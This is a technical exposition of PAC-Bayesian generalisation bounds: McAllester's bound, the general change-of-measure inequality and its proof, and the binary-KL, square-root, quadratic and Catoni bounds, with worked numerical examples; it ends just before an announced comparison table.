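# PAC-Bayesian bounds with a general function of hypothesis and sample, and their use on learning algorithms

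## Randomised predictors, priors and the generalisation gap

PAC-Bayesian bounds are results in statistical learning theory that limit how much worse a predictor can do on new data than it did on its training data. They apply to randomised predictors, which a learning algorithm draws from a distribution it has fitted to the data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's term for a guarantee that holds with high probability and up to a small error. "Bayes" refers to the two distributions in every such bound, a prior and a posterior, although the posterior need not come from Bayes' rule. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson gave a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997, and McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, gave the bound from which most later work starts. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, mentions hundreds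 of papers since then and attributes part of the recent interest to the success of these bounds on neural networks. Many PAC-Bayesian bounds are special cases of one inequality, which holds for any chosen function of predictor and sample.

### The learning problem

A learner receives a sample S of n independent examples from the same unknown distribution. In image classification, an example is a picture with its label. A hypothesis h is a candidate predictor, such as a neural network with fixed weights. A loss function ℓ(h,z) scores h on an example z. Here the loss lies between 0 and 1, and the most common choice is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

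The true risk L(h) is the expected loss of h on a new example. The empirical risk L̂(h,S) is its average loss on the n examples in the sample S. The generalisation gap is L(h) − L̂(h,S). The true risk cannot be computed because the data distribution is unknown, so the aim is to bound the gap.

The generalisation gap is easy to bound for a hypothesis chosen before seeing the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, shows that the gap is at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1−δ. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this bound is about 0.015.

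A learner, however, chooses the hypothesis after looking at the sample, and the choice favours hypotheses that were lucky on it. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to picking an archer for a competition based on one trial shot each. If enough poor archers try out, one will probably hit the bullseye. A rule that labels twenty yes-or-no examples by coin flips gets them all right about once in a million tries. Among a million such rules, there is about a 60% chance that at least one gets a perfect score, even though each rule's true risk is one half.

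The usual fix is the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all the candidates. For M hypotheses it replaces ln(1/δ) by ln(M/δ), so a million candidates raise the limit in the example from 0.015 to only 0.030. Alquier describes ln M as the amount added for having to learn which of the M predictors is best. But the weights of a neural network are real numbers, so M is infinite and the argument no longer works.

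### Why a low training error guarantees nothing

Classical theory handles infinite sets of predictors by measuring how rich they are, for example by how well their members can fit arbitrary labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that this helps little with modern networks. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. Without explicit regularisation, a network with about 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing achieves. Trained the same way on the true labels, the network also reached 100% on the training set, but got 85.75% on the test set.

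The same happened with the larger images of ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 categories. A larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels there, although the researchers had not retuned any training settings for the task. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n points in d dimensions.

The two CIFAR-10 runs had the same architecture, sample size and training error of zero, yet one had a gap of about 0.14 and the other a gap of 0.90. A bound that depends only on those three things must allow for the larger gap, so it is useless for the run with the smaller one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) adds that if the networks had effectively been limited to a simple class, the training error on random labels would have been high. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin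 Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, conclude that the key to generalisation must lie deeper in the data. A useful bound therefore needs some quantity that reflects what training did with the particular sample.

### Priors and posteriors

In PAC-Bayesian analysis, that quantity compares two distributions over hypotheses. A learning algorithm maps a sample S to a distribution Q_S, called the posterior. Ordinary training with random initial weights is such a map, since the same data can lead to many different networks. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, formalise the map as a stochastic kernel, which makes the dependence of Q_S on the data explicit. In the basic setting, the predictor draws a fresh hypothesis from Q_S for each prediction. Its true risk L(Q_S) is the average of L(h) under Q_S, and its empirical risk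 L̂(Q_S,S) is the corresponding average on the sample.

The prior π is a reference distribution that the analyst fixes before seeing the sample, though some methods let it depend on the sample. Rivasplata and colleagues call it an "analytical device", which the learning algorithm may or may not use.

This differs from Bayesian inference, where the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, the probability of the data under each hypothesis. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, note that the validity of a Bayesian posterior depends on how well the prior and likelihood match the real source of the data. A PAC-Bayes bound does not require this match. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, states that the guarantee holds whether or not the prior is true. A badly chosen prior makes the bound large and often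 useless, but does not invalidate it.

### Density ratios and KL divergence

The comparison of posterior and prior rests on the density ratio, dQ/dπ(h), which is how many times more weight Q gives to h than π does. Take four hypotheses with prior weight 0.25 each, and suppose that training moves the weights to 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The density ratio is 2.8 for the favoured hypothesis and 0.4 for the others. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence is the average of the log ratio under Q:

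KL(Q,π) = E_{h∼Q} ln (dQ/dπ)(h) = 0.7 ln 2.8 + 0.3 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.45

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. If training had put all the weight on one hypothesis, the divergence would have been ln 4 ≈ 1.39. In general, a posterior concentrated on a single hypothesis h has divergence ln(1/π(h)). With a million equally weighted hypotheses this is 13.8, the same ln M as in the union bound. If a thousand of the million fit the data equally well, spreading the posterior evenly over them lowers the divergence to ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9.

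A continuous prior such as a Gaussian gives every single point probability zero, so a posterior on one exact setting of the weights has infinite divergence from it. This is why the theory works with randomised predictors. The divergence between two Gaussians of the same width σ is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². For large networks, narrowing the distribution of the weights can increase the divergence far more than shifting its centre. If training shifts each of a million weights by a tenth of σ, the divergence is 5,000. If it also narrows the distribution of each weight to a tenth of its prior width, that adds about 1.8 million.

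The binary KL is the same divergence between two coin flips, and it serves to compare error rates:

kl(q,p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p))

The binary KL divergence between an empirical risk of 0.5 and a true risk of 0.6 is about 0.020. Between 0 and 0.1 it is about 0.105, five times as large, although the gap is 0.1 in both cases. It is larger in the second case because a gap of that size is much less likely to arise by chance when the true error rate is low.

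### The Gibbs posterior and SGLD

The Gibbs posterior G_β, which appears throughout the subject, reweights the prior π by training loss. Its density relative to π is proportional to exp(−β L̂(h,S)), where β ≥ 0 is called the inverse temperature, a name from statistical physics. At β = 0 the Gibbs posterior is the prior. If two hypotheses have equal prior weight and training errors of 0.05 and 0.10, the first gets 1.6 times the weight of the second at β = 10, and 148 times at β = 100. As β tends to infinity, the distribution concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest training error. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and β = n, the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior.

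The Gibbs posterior is important in PAC-Bayes because it minimises L̂(Q,S) + KL(Q,π)/β over all distributions Q. This objective trades off fitting the data against staying near the prior π.

Sampling from it exactly is out of reach for a neural network, since the normalising constant is an integral over all possible weights. Langevin algorithms approximate it by adding noise to gradient descent. In stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), each step computes the gradient on a small random batch B_t of the training data. With a Gaussian prior of width σ centred at zero, the update is

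h_{t+1} = h_t − η [∇L̂(h_t,B_t) + h_t/(βσ²)] + √(2η/β) ξ_t

where η is the step size and ξ_t is a vector of independent standard Gaussian noise. The term h_t/(βσ²) pulls the weights back towards the centre of the prior, like the weight decay in ordinary training. The noise shrinks as β rises, and without it and the pull towards the prior, the formula is plain stochastic gradient descent.

### McAllester's bound

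McAllester's bound of 1999 limits the true risk of a randomised predictor by its empirical risk plus a penalty. With the constants of the 2003 journal version, which has a more direct proof, it reads as follows. For any prior π fixed in advance and any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1−δ over the sample, for all distributions Q at once,

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q,S) + √( (KL(Q,π) + ln(1/δ) + ln n + 2) / (2n − 1) )

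The term KL(Q,π) replaces the ln M of the union bound. Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, interprets it as the information gained in specialising from prior to posterior, which normally comes from the sample. With n = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.028 when the posterior equals the prior, 0.076 for a divergence of 100, and 0.50 for a divergence of 5,000, as in the Gaussian example. At a divergence of about 20,000, or 2n, the penalty reaches 1 and the bound is vacuous.

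The confidence term has little effect by comparison. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% increases the penalty at a divergence of 100 from 0.076 to 0.078. The ln n is an artefact that Maurer found "difficult to understand", and later work reduces it. The denominator gives the familiar rate, at which four times as much data halves the penalty if the divergence stays the same. The divergence usually changes, however, because the posterior depends on the sample and tends to move further from the prior as the sample grows.

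In the random-label experiment with ten classes, every hypothesis has a true risk of 0.9. A randomised predictor that fits 50,000 random labels perfectly therefore has a gap of 0.9, and the inequality can hold only if the predictor's divergence from the prior is at least about 81,000. The bound is valid with high probability for any prior fixed in advance, so choosing a different one does not remove this requirement. The bound does not require such a large divergence when the labels are true, but much of the later work depends on whether training on true labels actually ends near a prior that could have been written down beforehand.

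### What the guarantee covers

"With probability at least 1−δ" refers to the random draw of the sample. If a hundred laboratories each collected their own n examples and computed the bound with δ = 0.01, on average at most one would get a bound that is false. The guarantee does not mean that 99% of predictions are right, and it does not cover new data from a different distribution.

McAllester's bound also concerns an average over the posterior. Suppose that 95% of the posterior lies on perfect hypotheses and 5% on hypotheses that are always wrong. The average risk is 0.05, but somebody who draws one hypothesis and deploys it has a 5% chance of deploying one that is always wrong. Practitioners usually deploy a single network. In *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, Leblanc and Germain (2025) consider classical PAC-Bayes unusable in many practical situations because it needs random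 predictions, and they use it to derive guarantees for single deterministic classifiers. Their bounds were up to twice as tight as the usual baselines, though the classifiers were sometimes less accurate.

A single-draw bound meets the same need while keeping the randomness in training. It holds with probability at least 1−δ over the joint draw of the sample and one hypothesis h from Q_S. It replaces the KL divergence with the log density ratio at the drawn hypothesis. In the example with four hypotheses, this ratio is 1.03 if the favoured one is drawn and −0.92 otherwise, and its average is the KL divergence, 0.45. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) ranks single-draw bounds as the hardest kind to obtain. They also need more care in use, because the guarantee covers one algorithm and one draw, and redrawing until a good hypothesis turns up voids it. McAllester's bound holds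 for all posteriors at once, so a practitioner may try several and keep the one with the best bound.

Bounds also differ in whether they can be evaluated. An empirical bound contains only quantities available from the data, and yields a risk certificate such as "true risk at most 0.12, with probability 0.99". An oracle bound compares the predictor's risk with the best achievable in the hypothesis set, which depends on the unknown distribution. It gives no certificate, but Alquier points out that it can show whether more data would lower the 0.12 or whether that is already the best these predictors can do. McAllester's bound is empirical, but computing it requires KL(Q,π), which has a short formula for Gaussians but is hard to compute numerically for a Gibbs posterior over the weights of a network.

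## The general inequality and its proof

McAllester's bound applies to one quantity, the generalisation gap, and assumes a bounded loss, independent examples and a prior fixed in advance. Its proof compares the posterior with the prior and shows that averages of independent, bounded losses are rarely far from their expectation. In 2020 Rivasplata and colleagues separated these two steps. Their basic inequality uses only the comparison and holds for any function of hypothesis and sample.

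### The statement

Let F(h,S) be any real-valued function of a hypothesis and a sample, subject only to measurability, a technical condition that makes its averages well defined. F might be the generalisation gap times a thousand, for example, or the squared gap times n. Let π_S be a prior that may depend on the sample, and Q_S the posterior. The exponential moment of F is

ξ = E_S E_{h∼π_S} exp F(h,S)

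To estimate ξ by simulation, one would draw many samples, draw one hypothesis from the prior for each, and average exp F. Because the exponential grows fast, rare large values of F can dominate ξ.

The theorem has a single-draw form and an averaged form. In the single-draw form, with probability at least 1−δ over the joint draw of a sample S and a hypothesis h from Q_S,

F(h,S) ≤ ln (dQ_S/dπ_S)(h) + ln(ξ/δ)

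In the averaged form, with probability at least 1−δ over the sample alone,

E_{h∼Q_S} F(h,S) ≤ KL(Q_S,π_S) + ln(ξ/δ)

The density ratio exists only if the posterior puts no weight where the prior puts none. Otherwise the KL divergence is infinite by convention.

On its own, the theorem implies nothing about learning. For example, if F is always 5, then ξ = e⁵, and the averaged form reduces to 5 ≤ KL(Q_S,π_S) + 5 + ln(1/δ), which is trivially true. A useful bound needs a function F that is large whenever the generalisation gap is large, but whose exponential moment we can show to be small.

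### The proof

The proof uses Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative random variable exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. For instance, at most one household in a hundred can have more than a hundred times the average income.

Define D(h,S) as F(h,S) minus the log density ratio:

D(h,S) = F(h,S) − ln (dQ_S/dπ_S)(h)

The first step is a change of measure, which turns an average under the posterior into an average under the prior. Dividing by the density ratio cancels the extra weight that the posterior gives to each hypothesis, so

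E_{h∼Q_S} exp D(h,S) = E_{h∼Q_S} [ exp F(h,S) / (dQ_S/dπ_S)(h) ] ≤ E_{h∼π_S} exp F(h,S)

Rivasplata and colleagues write this step as an equality, which is correct if the posterior gives some weight to every hypothesis that the prior does. If the posterior gives zero weight to some of these hypotheses, the left side lacks their terms, which are positive, so the inequality still holds. Averaging both sides over the sample gives E_S E_{h∼Q_S} exp D(h,S) ≤ ξ.

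The earlier example has four hypotheses, with prior weights of 0.25 each and posterior weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If exp F on some sample is 4 for the favoured hypothesis and 1 for the others, its prior average is 7/4 = 1.75. The density ratio is 2.8 for the favoured hypothesis and 0.4 for the others, so the posterior average of exp D is 0.7 × 4/2.8 + 3 × 0.1 × 1/0.4, which is also 1.75.

The single-draw form follows from Markov's inequality. Under the joint draw of S and h, exp D is positive and has mean at most ξ, so it is at most ξ/δ with probability at least 1−δ. Taking logarithms gives the result.

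The averaged form needs one more step, Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, such as the exponential, the function of an average is at most the average of the function. With the sample held fixed, the posterior average of D is E_{h∼Q_S} F(h,S) − KL(Q_S,π_S), so

exp( E_{h∼Q_S} F(h,S) − KL(Q_S,π_S) ) ≤ E_{h∼Q_S} exp D(h,S)

In the example, the left side is 1.69 and the right side is 1.75. The right side now depends only on the sample, and its mean is at most ξ. Applying Markov's inequality and taking a logarithm completes the proof.

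### One hypothesis out of a thousand

Suppose that a learner chooses among 1,000 hypotheses. The prior is uniform, and the posterior puts all its weight on the hypothesis with the lowest training error. The density ratio there is 1/0.001 = 1,000, so the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The draw from the posterior involves no chance, and both forms of the theorem reduce to

F(h,S) ≤ 6.9 + ln(1/δ) + ln ξ

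To turn this into a statement about risk, let F be λ(L(h) − L̂(h,S)) for some fixed λ > 0. With losses between 0 and 1 and independent examples, a lemma due to Hoeffding gives ln ξ ≤ λ²/(8n). At δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is 4.6, and dividing by λ gives

L(h) − L̂(h,S) ≤ 11.5/λ + λ/(8n)

With 10,000 examples, the best λ is about 960, and the gap is at most 0.024. The bound was 0.015 for a hypothesis fixed in advance, so allowing a choice among a thousand hypotheses adds 0.009 to the bound.

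The union bound gives the same 0.024. Blanchard and Fleuret's *Occam's hammer* describes the union bound as distributing the failure probability over the hypotheses. Each h gets the share δπ(h), here 0.00001, and replacing δ by this share adds ln(1/π(h)) to the limit. With a Gaussian prior every share is zero, but the density ratio is still defined.

If the prior is uniform over N hypotheses and the posterior is uniform over M of them, the divergence is ln(N/M) (Bégin, Germain and colleagues, 2016, *PAC-Bayesian Bounds based on the Rényi Divergence*). For a posterior uniform over ten of the thousand hypotheses, the divergence is 4.6, and the limit on the gap becomes 0.021 after λ is readjusted.

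The two forms of the theorem differ when the posterior is uneven. If it puts probability 0.9 on one hypothesis and spreads 0.1 evenly over the other 999, the KL divergence is 5.9. The corresponding term in the single-draw form is 6.8 if the learner draws the most probable hypothesis and −2.3 if it draws any other. A negative term makes the bound tighter than it would be for a hypothesis drawn from the prior. The learner rarely draws any given one of the other hypotheses, so when it does, the bound can fail more often without exceeding that hypothesis's share of δ.

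### Where the usual assumptions enter

The proof makes no use of a loss function or a risk. It works for any distribution of the sample, including one with dependent examples, and for a prior computed from the sample. As Rivasplata and colleagues stress, the three usual assumptions matter only afterwards, when someone has to bound ξ. With a fixed prior, the two averages in ξ can change places:

E_S E_{h∼π} exp F(h,S) = E_{h∼π} E_S exp F(h,S)

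On the right, the hypothesis is drawn first and the sample second, so the inner average is for a hypothesis chosen without knowledge of the data, which is the easy case from the start of the subject. Since the n losses are then independent, the expectation of the exponential of their sum is a product of n expectations, and each factor is bounded because the losses are.

Even for this calculation, the examples need not share one distribution. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, assumes only that they are independent, and defines the true risk of h as the average of its n error probabilities p₁, …, p_n. For the 0–1 loss,

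ln E_S exp(−λL̂(h,S)) = Σᵢ ln(1 − pᵢ(1 − e^{−λ/n})) ≤ n ln(1 − L(h)(1 − e^{−λ/n}))

The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave. The right side is the moment for n identically distributed examples with error probability L(h), so variation in error probability among the examples can only reduce the moment.

If the loss is unbounded, ξ may be infinite, and the theorem is then true but uninformative. For some unbounded losses, however, ξ is finite. One example Rivasplata and colleagues work out is linear regression with squared loss, where neither the inputs nor the labels need to be bounded.

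With a sample-dependent prior, the averages over hypotheses and samples cannot be swapped, because the prior depends on the sample. In the earlier example, a million rules label twenty examples by coin flips, and each has a true risk of one half. Suppose F is 20(L(h) − L̂(h,S)). With a uniform prior, ln ξ is 2.4, and a posterior on the best-scoring rule has a KL divergence of 13.8. If the prior instead puts all its weight on the best-scoring rule, the divergence drops to zero, but ln ξ rises to 9.7, because the best rule usually gets all twenty examples right, or all but one, which makes F 10 or 9. Most of the penalty for selection has moved from the divergence into ξ. The total is smaller than before, 9.7 against 16.2, but calculating it required the true risk of every rule, which a learner does not know. Work on sample-dependent priors is therefore largely about bounding ξ without knowing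 the true risks.

### From the average of F to the average risk

The averaged form limits the posterior average of F, while a user normally wants to know the average risk L(Q_S). The two are easy to connect if F is a convex function of the true and empirical risks, called a comparator. Write F(h,S) = C(L(h), L̂(h,S)) with C convex. By Jensen's inequality, C applied to the average risks is at most the average of C, and so, with probability at least 1−δ over the sample,

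C( L(Q_S), L̂(Q_S,S) ) ≤ KL(Q_S,π_S) + ln(ξ/δ)

Most PAC-Bayesian bounds follow from this inequality. One chooses C, bounds ξ, and solves for L(Q_S). Setting C to a multiple of the squared difference leads to a bound of McAllester's type, and setting it to n times the binary KL leads to a tighter one.

The extra use of Jensen's inequality can loosen the bound. Take C = 2n(L − L̂)², and suppose the gap is 0 on half the posterior and 0.2 on the other half. The average squared gap is 0.02, but the square of the average gap is 0.01, so even if the averaged form were exact, the limit on the average gap would be too large by a factor of √2. This step does not loosen the bound when the comparator is linear. The single-draw form does not need convexity, since it involves no average over hypotheses.

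The second theorem of Rivasplata and colleagues states the template for convex functions of any finite number of quantities, so a comparator could also include the variance of the losses on the sample, for example.

### One posterior rule or all posteriors at once

With probability at least 1−δ, McAllester's bound holds for all distributions Q at once. In the 2020 theorem, the inequality holds with probability at least 1−δ for any given rule that maps samples to posteriors, so the samples on which it fails may differ from one rule to the next. With a hundred rules and δ = 0.01, the inequality could fail for at least one rule on every possible sample. The theorem as worded therefore seems to give no guarantee to someone who looks at the results before choosing a rule.

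Rivasplata and colleagues prefer their wording because it makes explicit that the posterior depends on the data. They add that one rule can cover a family of distributions, such as Gaussians whose centre and width the learner fits to the sample. But for the averaged form, the stronger version also holds, so nobody has to choose between the two.

The reason is an identity that Catoni uses. Let G be the distribution whose density relative to the prior is proportional to exp F(h,S). For every Q with finite divergence from the prior,

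ln E_{h∼π_S} exp F(h,S) = E_{h∼Q} F(h,S) − KL(Q,π_S) + KL(Q,G)

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when Q = G, so the left side is the maximum of E_{h∼Q} F − KL(Q,π_S) over all Q. This is Donsker and Varadhan's variational formula (1975). In the example with four hypotheses, the left side is ln 1.75 = 0.560. The posterior gives 0.970 − 0.446 = 0.525. The difference from 0.560 is 0.035, which is the posterior's divergence from G. G has a weight of 0.571 on one hypothesis and 0.143 on each of the other three.

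Maurer (2024), in *Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms*, applies Markov's inequality to E_{h∼π_S} exp F(h,S), which depends on the sample but not on any posterior. This expectation is at most ξ/δ with probability at least 1−δ. Whenever this bound holds, the averaged inequality holds for every Q, however it was chosen. Maurer presents the result as a quotation of the 2020 theorem, but its wording is stronger because it says "for all".

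The fixed-rule version essentially implies the uniform one. G is a rule that maps samples to distributions, and it is the hardest case for the inequality because it gives more weight to hypotheses with larger F. Applying the fixed-rule theorem to G gives E_{h∼π_S} exp F(h,S) ≤ ξ/δ, which implies the inequality for every other posterior. Catoni notes more generally that, apart from questions of measurability, taking the worst distribution for each sample is the same as taking the worst rule.

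As with McAllester's bound, a practitioner can therefore use the averaged form for any F to compare posteriors Q, and can even use the bound as a training objective. However, the function F, including any constant such as λ, and the way of constructing the prior must be fixed beforehand. Trying ten values of λ requires a union bound, which adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the right side.

The single-draw form has no such extension. Once the learner has drawn h, the right side depends on the posterior only through its density ratio at h. One could then choose a posterior whose density ratio at h is close to zero, making the right side arbitrarily low. This does not work in the averaged form, because the left side is averaged under the same Q and the divergence cannot be negative.

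The thousand hypotheses show how large the error can be. Suppose exp F is independently 1,000 with probability 0.001 for each hypothesis, and close to zero otherwise. Then ξ is about 1, and ln(ξ/δ) is 4.6 at δ = 0.01. A learner that draws from the uniform prior has a density ratio of 1, so its limit on F is 4.6. This limit fails only if the learner draws a hypothesis with F = ln 1,000 = 6.9, which happens with probability 0.1%. But 63% of samples contain at least one such hypothesis, and a learner that searched for it and then reported the prior as its posterior would exceed the limit on all of those samples. Its real posterior has a density ratio of 1,000 at the hypothesis it found, so the correct limit is 6.9 + 4.6 = 11.5, and F stays below it.

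### Where the theorem came from

Every step of the proof predates the 2020 paper. Catoni's 2007 monograph contains an averaged form that holds for all posteriors at once, proved mainly with the variational formula, and a single-draw form for a posterior rule fixed in advance. Both concern one family of functions, λ times the difference between a transformed true risk and the empirical risk, and both require a prior that does not depend on the sample. For the Gibbs posterior with β = λ, the two bounds have the same right-hand side, because L̂(h,S) plus 1/λ times the log density ratio is the same for every h and so equals its average. A single draw from this posterior therefore has the same numerical guarantee as the average.

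Single-draw results go back further. Blanchard and Fleuret, also writing in 2007, refer to results of this kind in two technical reports from 2004, one by Jean-Yves Audibert and the other an earlier text of Catoni's. Rivasplata and colleagues count Audibert's report among the general PAC-Bayes theorems with a fixed prior. The bound that Blanchard and Fleuret add is, for a draw whose empirical risk is below its true risk,

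kl( L̂(h,S), L(h) ) ≤ ln(n/δ)/n + ln₊(dQ_S/dπ)(h)/(n−1)

where ln₊ is the logarithm with negative values replaced by zero. It gives no discount for drawing a hypothesis that the posterior disfavours. The proof is of another kind, with no exponential moment and no change of measure. It starts from any valid bound for a single fixed hypothesis and extends it to random draws. The starting point could even be the exact tail of the binomial distribution, which is the sharpest bound available for one error rate. Blanchard and Fleuret concluded that neither approach contains the other.

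The free choice of comparator is clearest in Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2009), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers*. For independent data, the 0–1 loss and a fixed prior, they proved that with probability at least 1−δ, for all Q and any convex function C chosen in advance,

C( L̂(Q,S), L(Q) ) ≤ (1/n) [ KL(Q,π) + ln( (1/δ) E_S E_{h∼π} exp(nC(L̂(h,S), L(h))) ) ]

This is the template above with F = nC. Their half-page proof uses Markov's inequality, a change of measure, and Jensen's inequality twice. They also showed that the PAC-Bayes bounds known at the time, which earlier authors had proved separately, are corollaries of this result.

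Bégin and colleagues had already used such comparators in 2014 for transductive learning, where the learner sees the labels of m examples from a finite set of N and must classify the set. These m examples are not independent, which changes the calculation of the exponential moment but not the rest of the proof. In 2016 they arranged the proof as four inequalities, so that others can replace one and keep the rest. The first three are Jensen's inequality, the change of measure inequality and Markov's inequality. The fourth makes ξ computable by replacing it with its largest value over all true risks between 0 and 1. This is possible because the number of training errors of a fixed classifier follows a binomial distribution that depends only on its true risk.

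They then replaced the change-of-measure step with one based on the Rényi divergence, a family that includes KL as a limiting case. The new step needs the average under the prior of a power of the comparator rather than an exponential, but its divergence is at least as large as KL.

Rivasplata and colleagues observed that the argument still holds without the remaining restrictions, so F need not be convex or involve the risks, the sample can have any distribution, and the prior can depend on the sample. They believed the theorem was new in this form, but acknowledged earlier general versions with fixed priors. In *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) attribute the single-draw form to the 2020 paper, although Catoni had proved it for one family of functions thirteen years earlier.

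The survey also describes a 2024 extension by Dupuis and colleagues that replaces the hypothesis h with a set of hypotheses, such as all the weight settings a network passes through during training. The prior and posterior become distributions over sets, and F becomes a function of a set and a sample, such as the largest generalisation gap in the set. The same proof applies because it does not require h to be a single predictor.

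## Choosing the function: how particular bounds follow

A particular PAC-Bayesian bound follows from the general inequality in two steps. One chooses the function F, and then finds an upper limit on its exponential moment ξ. Since the two expectations in ξ can change places when the prior is fixed in advance, and an average over the prior is at most the largest value in it, the second step reduces to a calculation about a single hypothesis:

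ξ = E_{h∼π} E_S exp F(h,S) ≤ sup_h E_S exp F(h,S)

If F depends only on the two risks and the loss is 0 or 1, L(h) determines the expectation on the right, because the number of errors is binomial. The number of hypotheses and the shape of the prior don't affect this limit and enter the bound only through the KL divergence.

### The moment of the binary KL

Take F = n·kl(L̂(h,S), L(h)) and a hypothesis with true risk p. The probability of exactly k errors contains the factor p^k(1−p)^{n−k}, and exp F contains the same factor in its denominator. The two cancel, as *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) shows line by line, which leaves

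E_S exp F(h,S) = Σ_{k=0}^{n} (n choose k) (k/n)^k (1−k/n)^{n−k}

The moment is therefore the same for every hypothesis with a true risk strictly between 0 and 1, so computing it does not require knowing that risk. For n = 2, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5.

Each term is the probability of exactly k heads in n flips of a coin that lands heads with probability k/n. No term exceeds 1, so the sum is at most n + 1, which is the constant in an early version of the bound by John Langford and Matthias Seeger. But most terms are much smaller than 1. Maurer used Stirling's formula for factorials to prove that the sum lies between √n and 2√n when n is at least 8. With 60,000 examples, this lowers the limit on ξ from 60,001 to 490, and the corresponding term in the bound from 11.0 to 6.2. Maurer called the improvement "not spectacular", but with 10,000 examples it reduces the failure probability for the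 same numerical limit from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

The result extends to any loss between 0 and 1. Replacing a loss of 0.3 with a coin flip that gives 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise keeps the mean the same but spreads out the values, which can only raise the expectation of a convex function. Since exp F is convex in the n losses, its expectation is at most what it would be with coin flips, so ξ ≤ 2√n still holds.

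### Four functions and their bounds

It helps to have one symbol for the complexity term that recurs below:

κ = [ KL(Q,π) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n

With F = n·kl, the averaged form of the general inequality gives the binary KL bound, also called Seeger's bound. With probability at least 1−δ, for all Q at once,

kl( L̂(Q,S), L(Q) ) ≤ κ

Alquier calls this bound very central to the theory, because many others follow from it.

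The square-root bound, which is of McAllester's type, comes from F = 2n(L(h) − L̂(h,S))². Pinsker's inequality, 2(p−q)² ≤ kl(q,p), shows that this F never exceeds n·kl, so its moment is also at most 2√n. Solving for the true risk gives

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q,S) + √(κ/2)

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, point out that McAllester's own proof corresponds to a slightly smaller function, (2n−1)(L − L̂)², which is why the 2003 bound has 2n−1 in its denominator.

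The quadratic bound uses F = n(L(h) − L̂(h,S))²/(2L(h)). A refined form of Pinsker's inequality states that (p−q)²/(2p) ≤ kl(q,p) whenever q < p. It fails when the empirical risk is well above a small true risk, and there the function grows so fast that its moment has no common limit over all true risks. Setting F to zero whenever L̂ ≥ L repairs this. The function stays convex, and nothing is lost, since only an upper limit on the true risk is wanted. Then ξ ≤ 2√n as before, and L − L̂ ≤ √(2κL), which is a quadratic inequality in √L. Its solution is the bound that Rivasplata and colleagues give for this function:

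L(Q) ≤ ( √(L̂(Q,S) + κ/2) + √(κ/2) )²

When the training error is zero, this bound is 2κ and the square-root bound is √(κ/2). If the divergence stays the same as n grows, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the square-root bound shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n.

Catoni's bound uses a function whose moment is exactly 1 for the 0–1 loss. The expectation of exp(−λL̂(h,S)) is then (1 − L(h)(1 − e^{−λ/n}))ⁿ. Dividing by this expectation corresponds to the choice

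F(h,S) = −λL̂(h,S) − n ln( 1 − L(h)(1 − e^{−λ/n}) )

Since ln ξ is zero, no term in ln n appears. Solving for the true risk gives, for any λ > 0 fixed in advance,

L(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −(λL̂(Q,S) + KL(Q,π) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ] / (1 − e^{−λ/n})

The right side depends on the posterior only through λL̂(Q,S) + KL(Q,π), so the Gibbs posterior with β = λ minimises it. The binary KL bound has no such simple minimiser and may not be convex in the posterior. A practitioner may therefore train with one bound and compute the final certificate with another.

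All four functions also work in the single-draw form, with the same limits on ξ.

### Inverting the binary KL

The binary KL bound limits the divergence between two error rates, and a further step turns it into a limit on the true risk. For a fixed empirical risk q, kl(q,p) is zero at p = q and rises without limit as p moves from q towards 1. The largest true risk compatible with the bound is therefore

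kl⁻¹(q,κ) = sup{ p : kl(q,p) ≤ κ }

No explicit formula exists, and *Optimal PAC-Bayesian Posteriors for Stochastic Classifiers* (2019) uses a numerical root-finder, but repeatedly halving an interval is enough. For q = 0.02 and κ = 0.0085, the divergence is below κ at p = 0.04, where it is 0.0063, and above κ at p = 0.05, where it is 0.0121. Further halving gives p = 0.0439. Starting from the interval between 0.02 and 1, twenty halvings determine p to within a millionth.

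The divergence also rises as p falls below q, so the equation has a second solution at 0.0068. Both limits come from the same inequality, so with probability at least 1−δ the true risk lies between 0.7% and 4.4%.

### The bounds on one example

Suppose a randomised predictor trained on 60,000 examples has an empirical risk of 0.02 and a KL divergence of 500 from the prior, and let δ = 0.05. Then ln(2√n/δ) is 9.2 and κ is 0.0085, as in the calculation above. The table gives the resulting limits on the true risk, and the limits for empirical risks of 0 and 0.2 at the same divergence.

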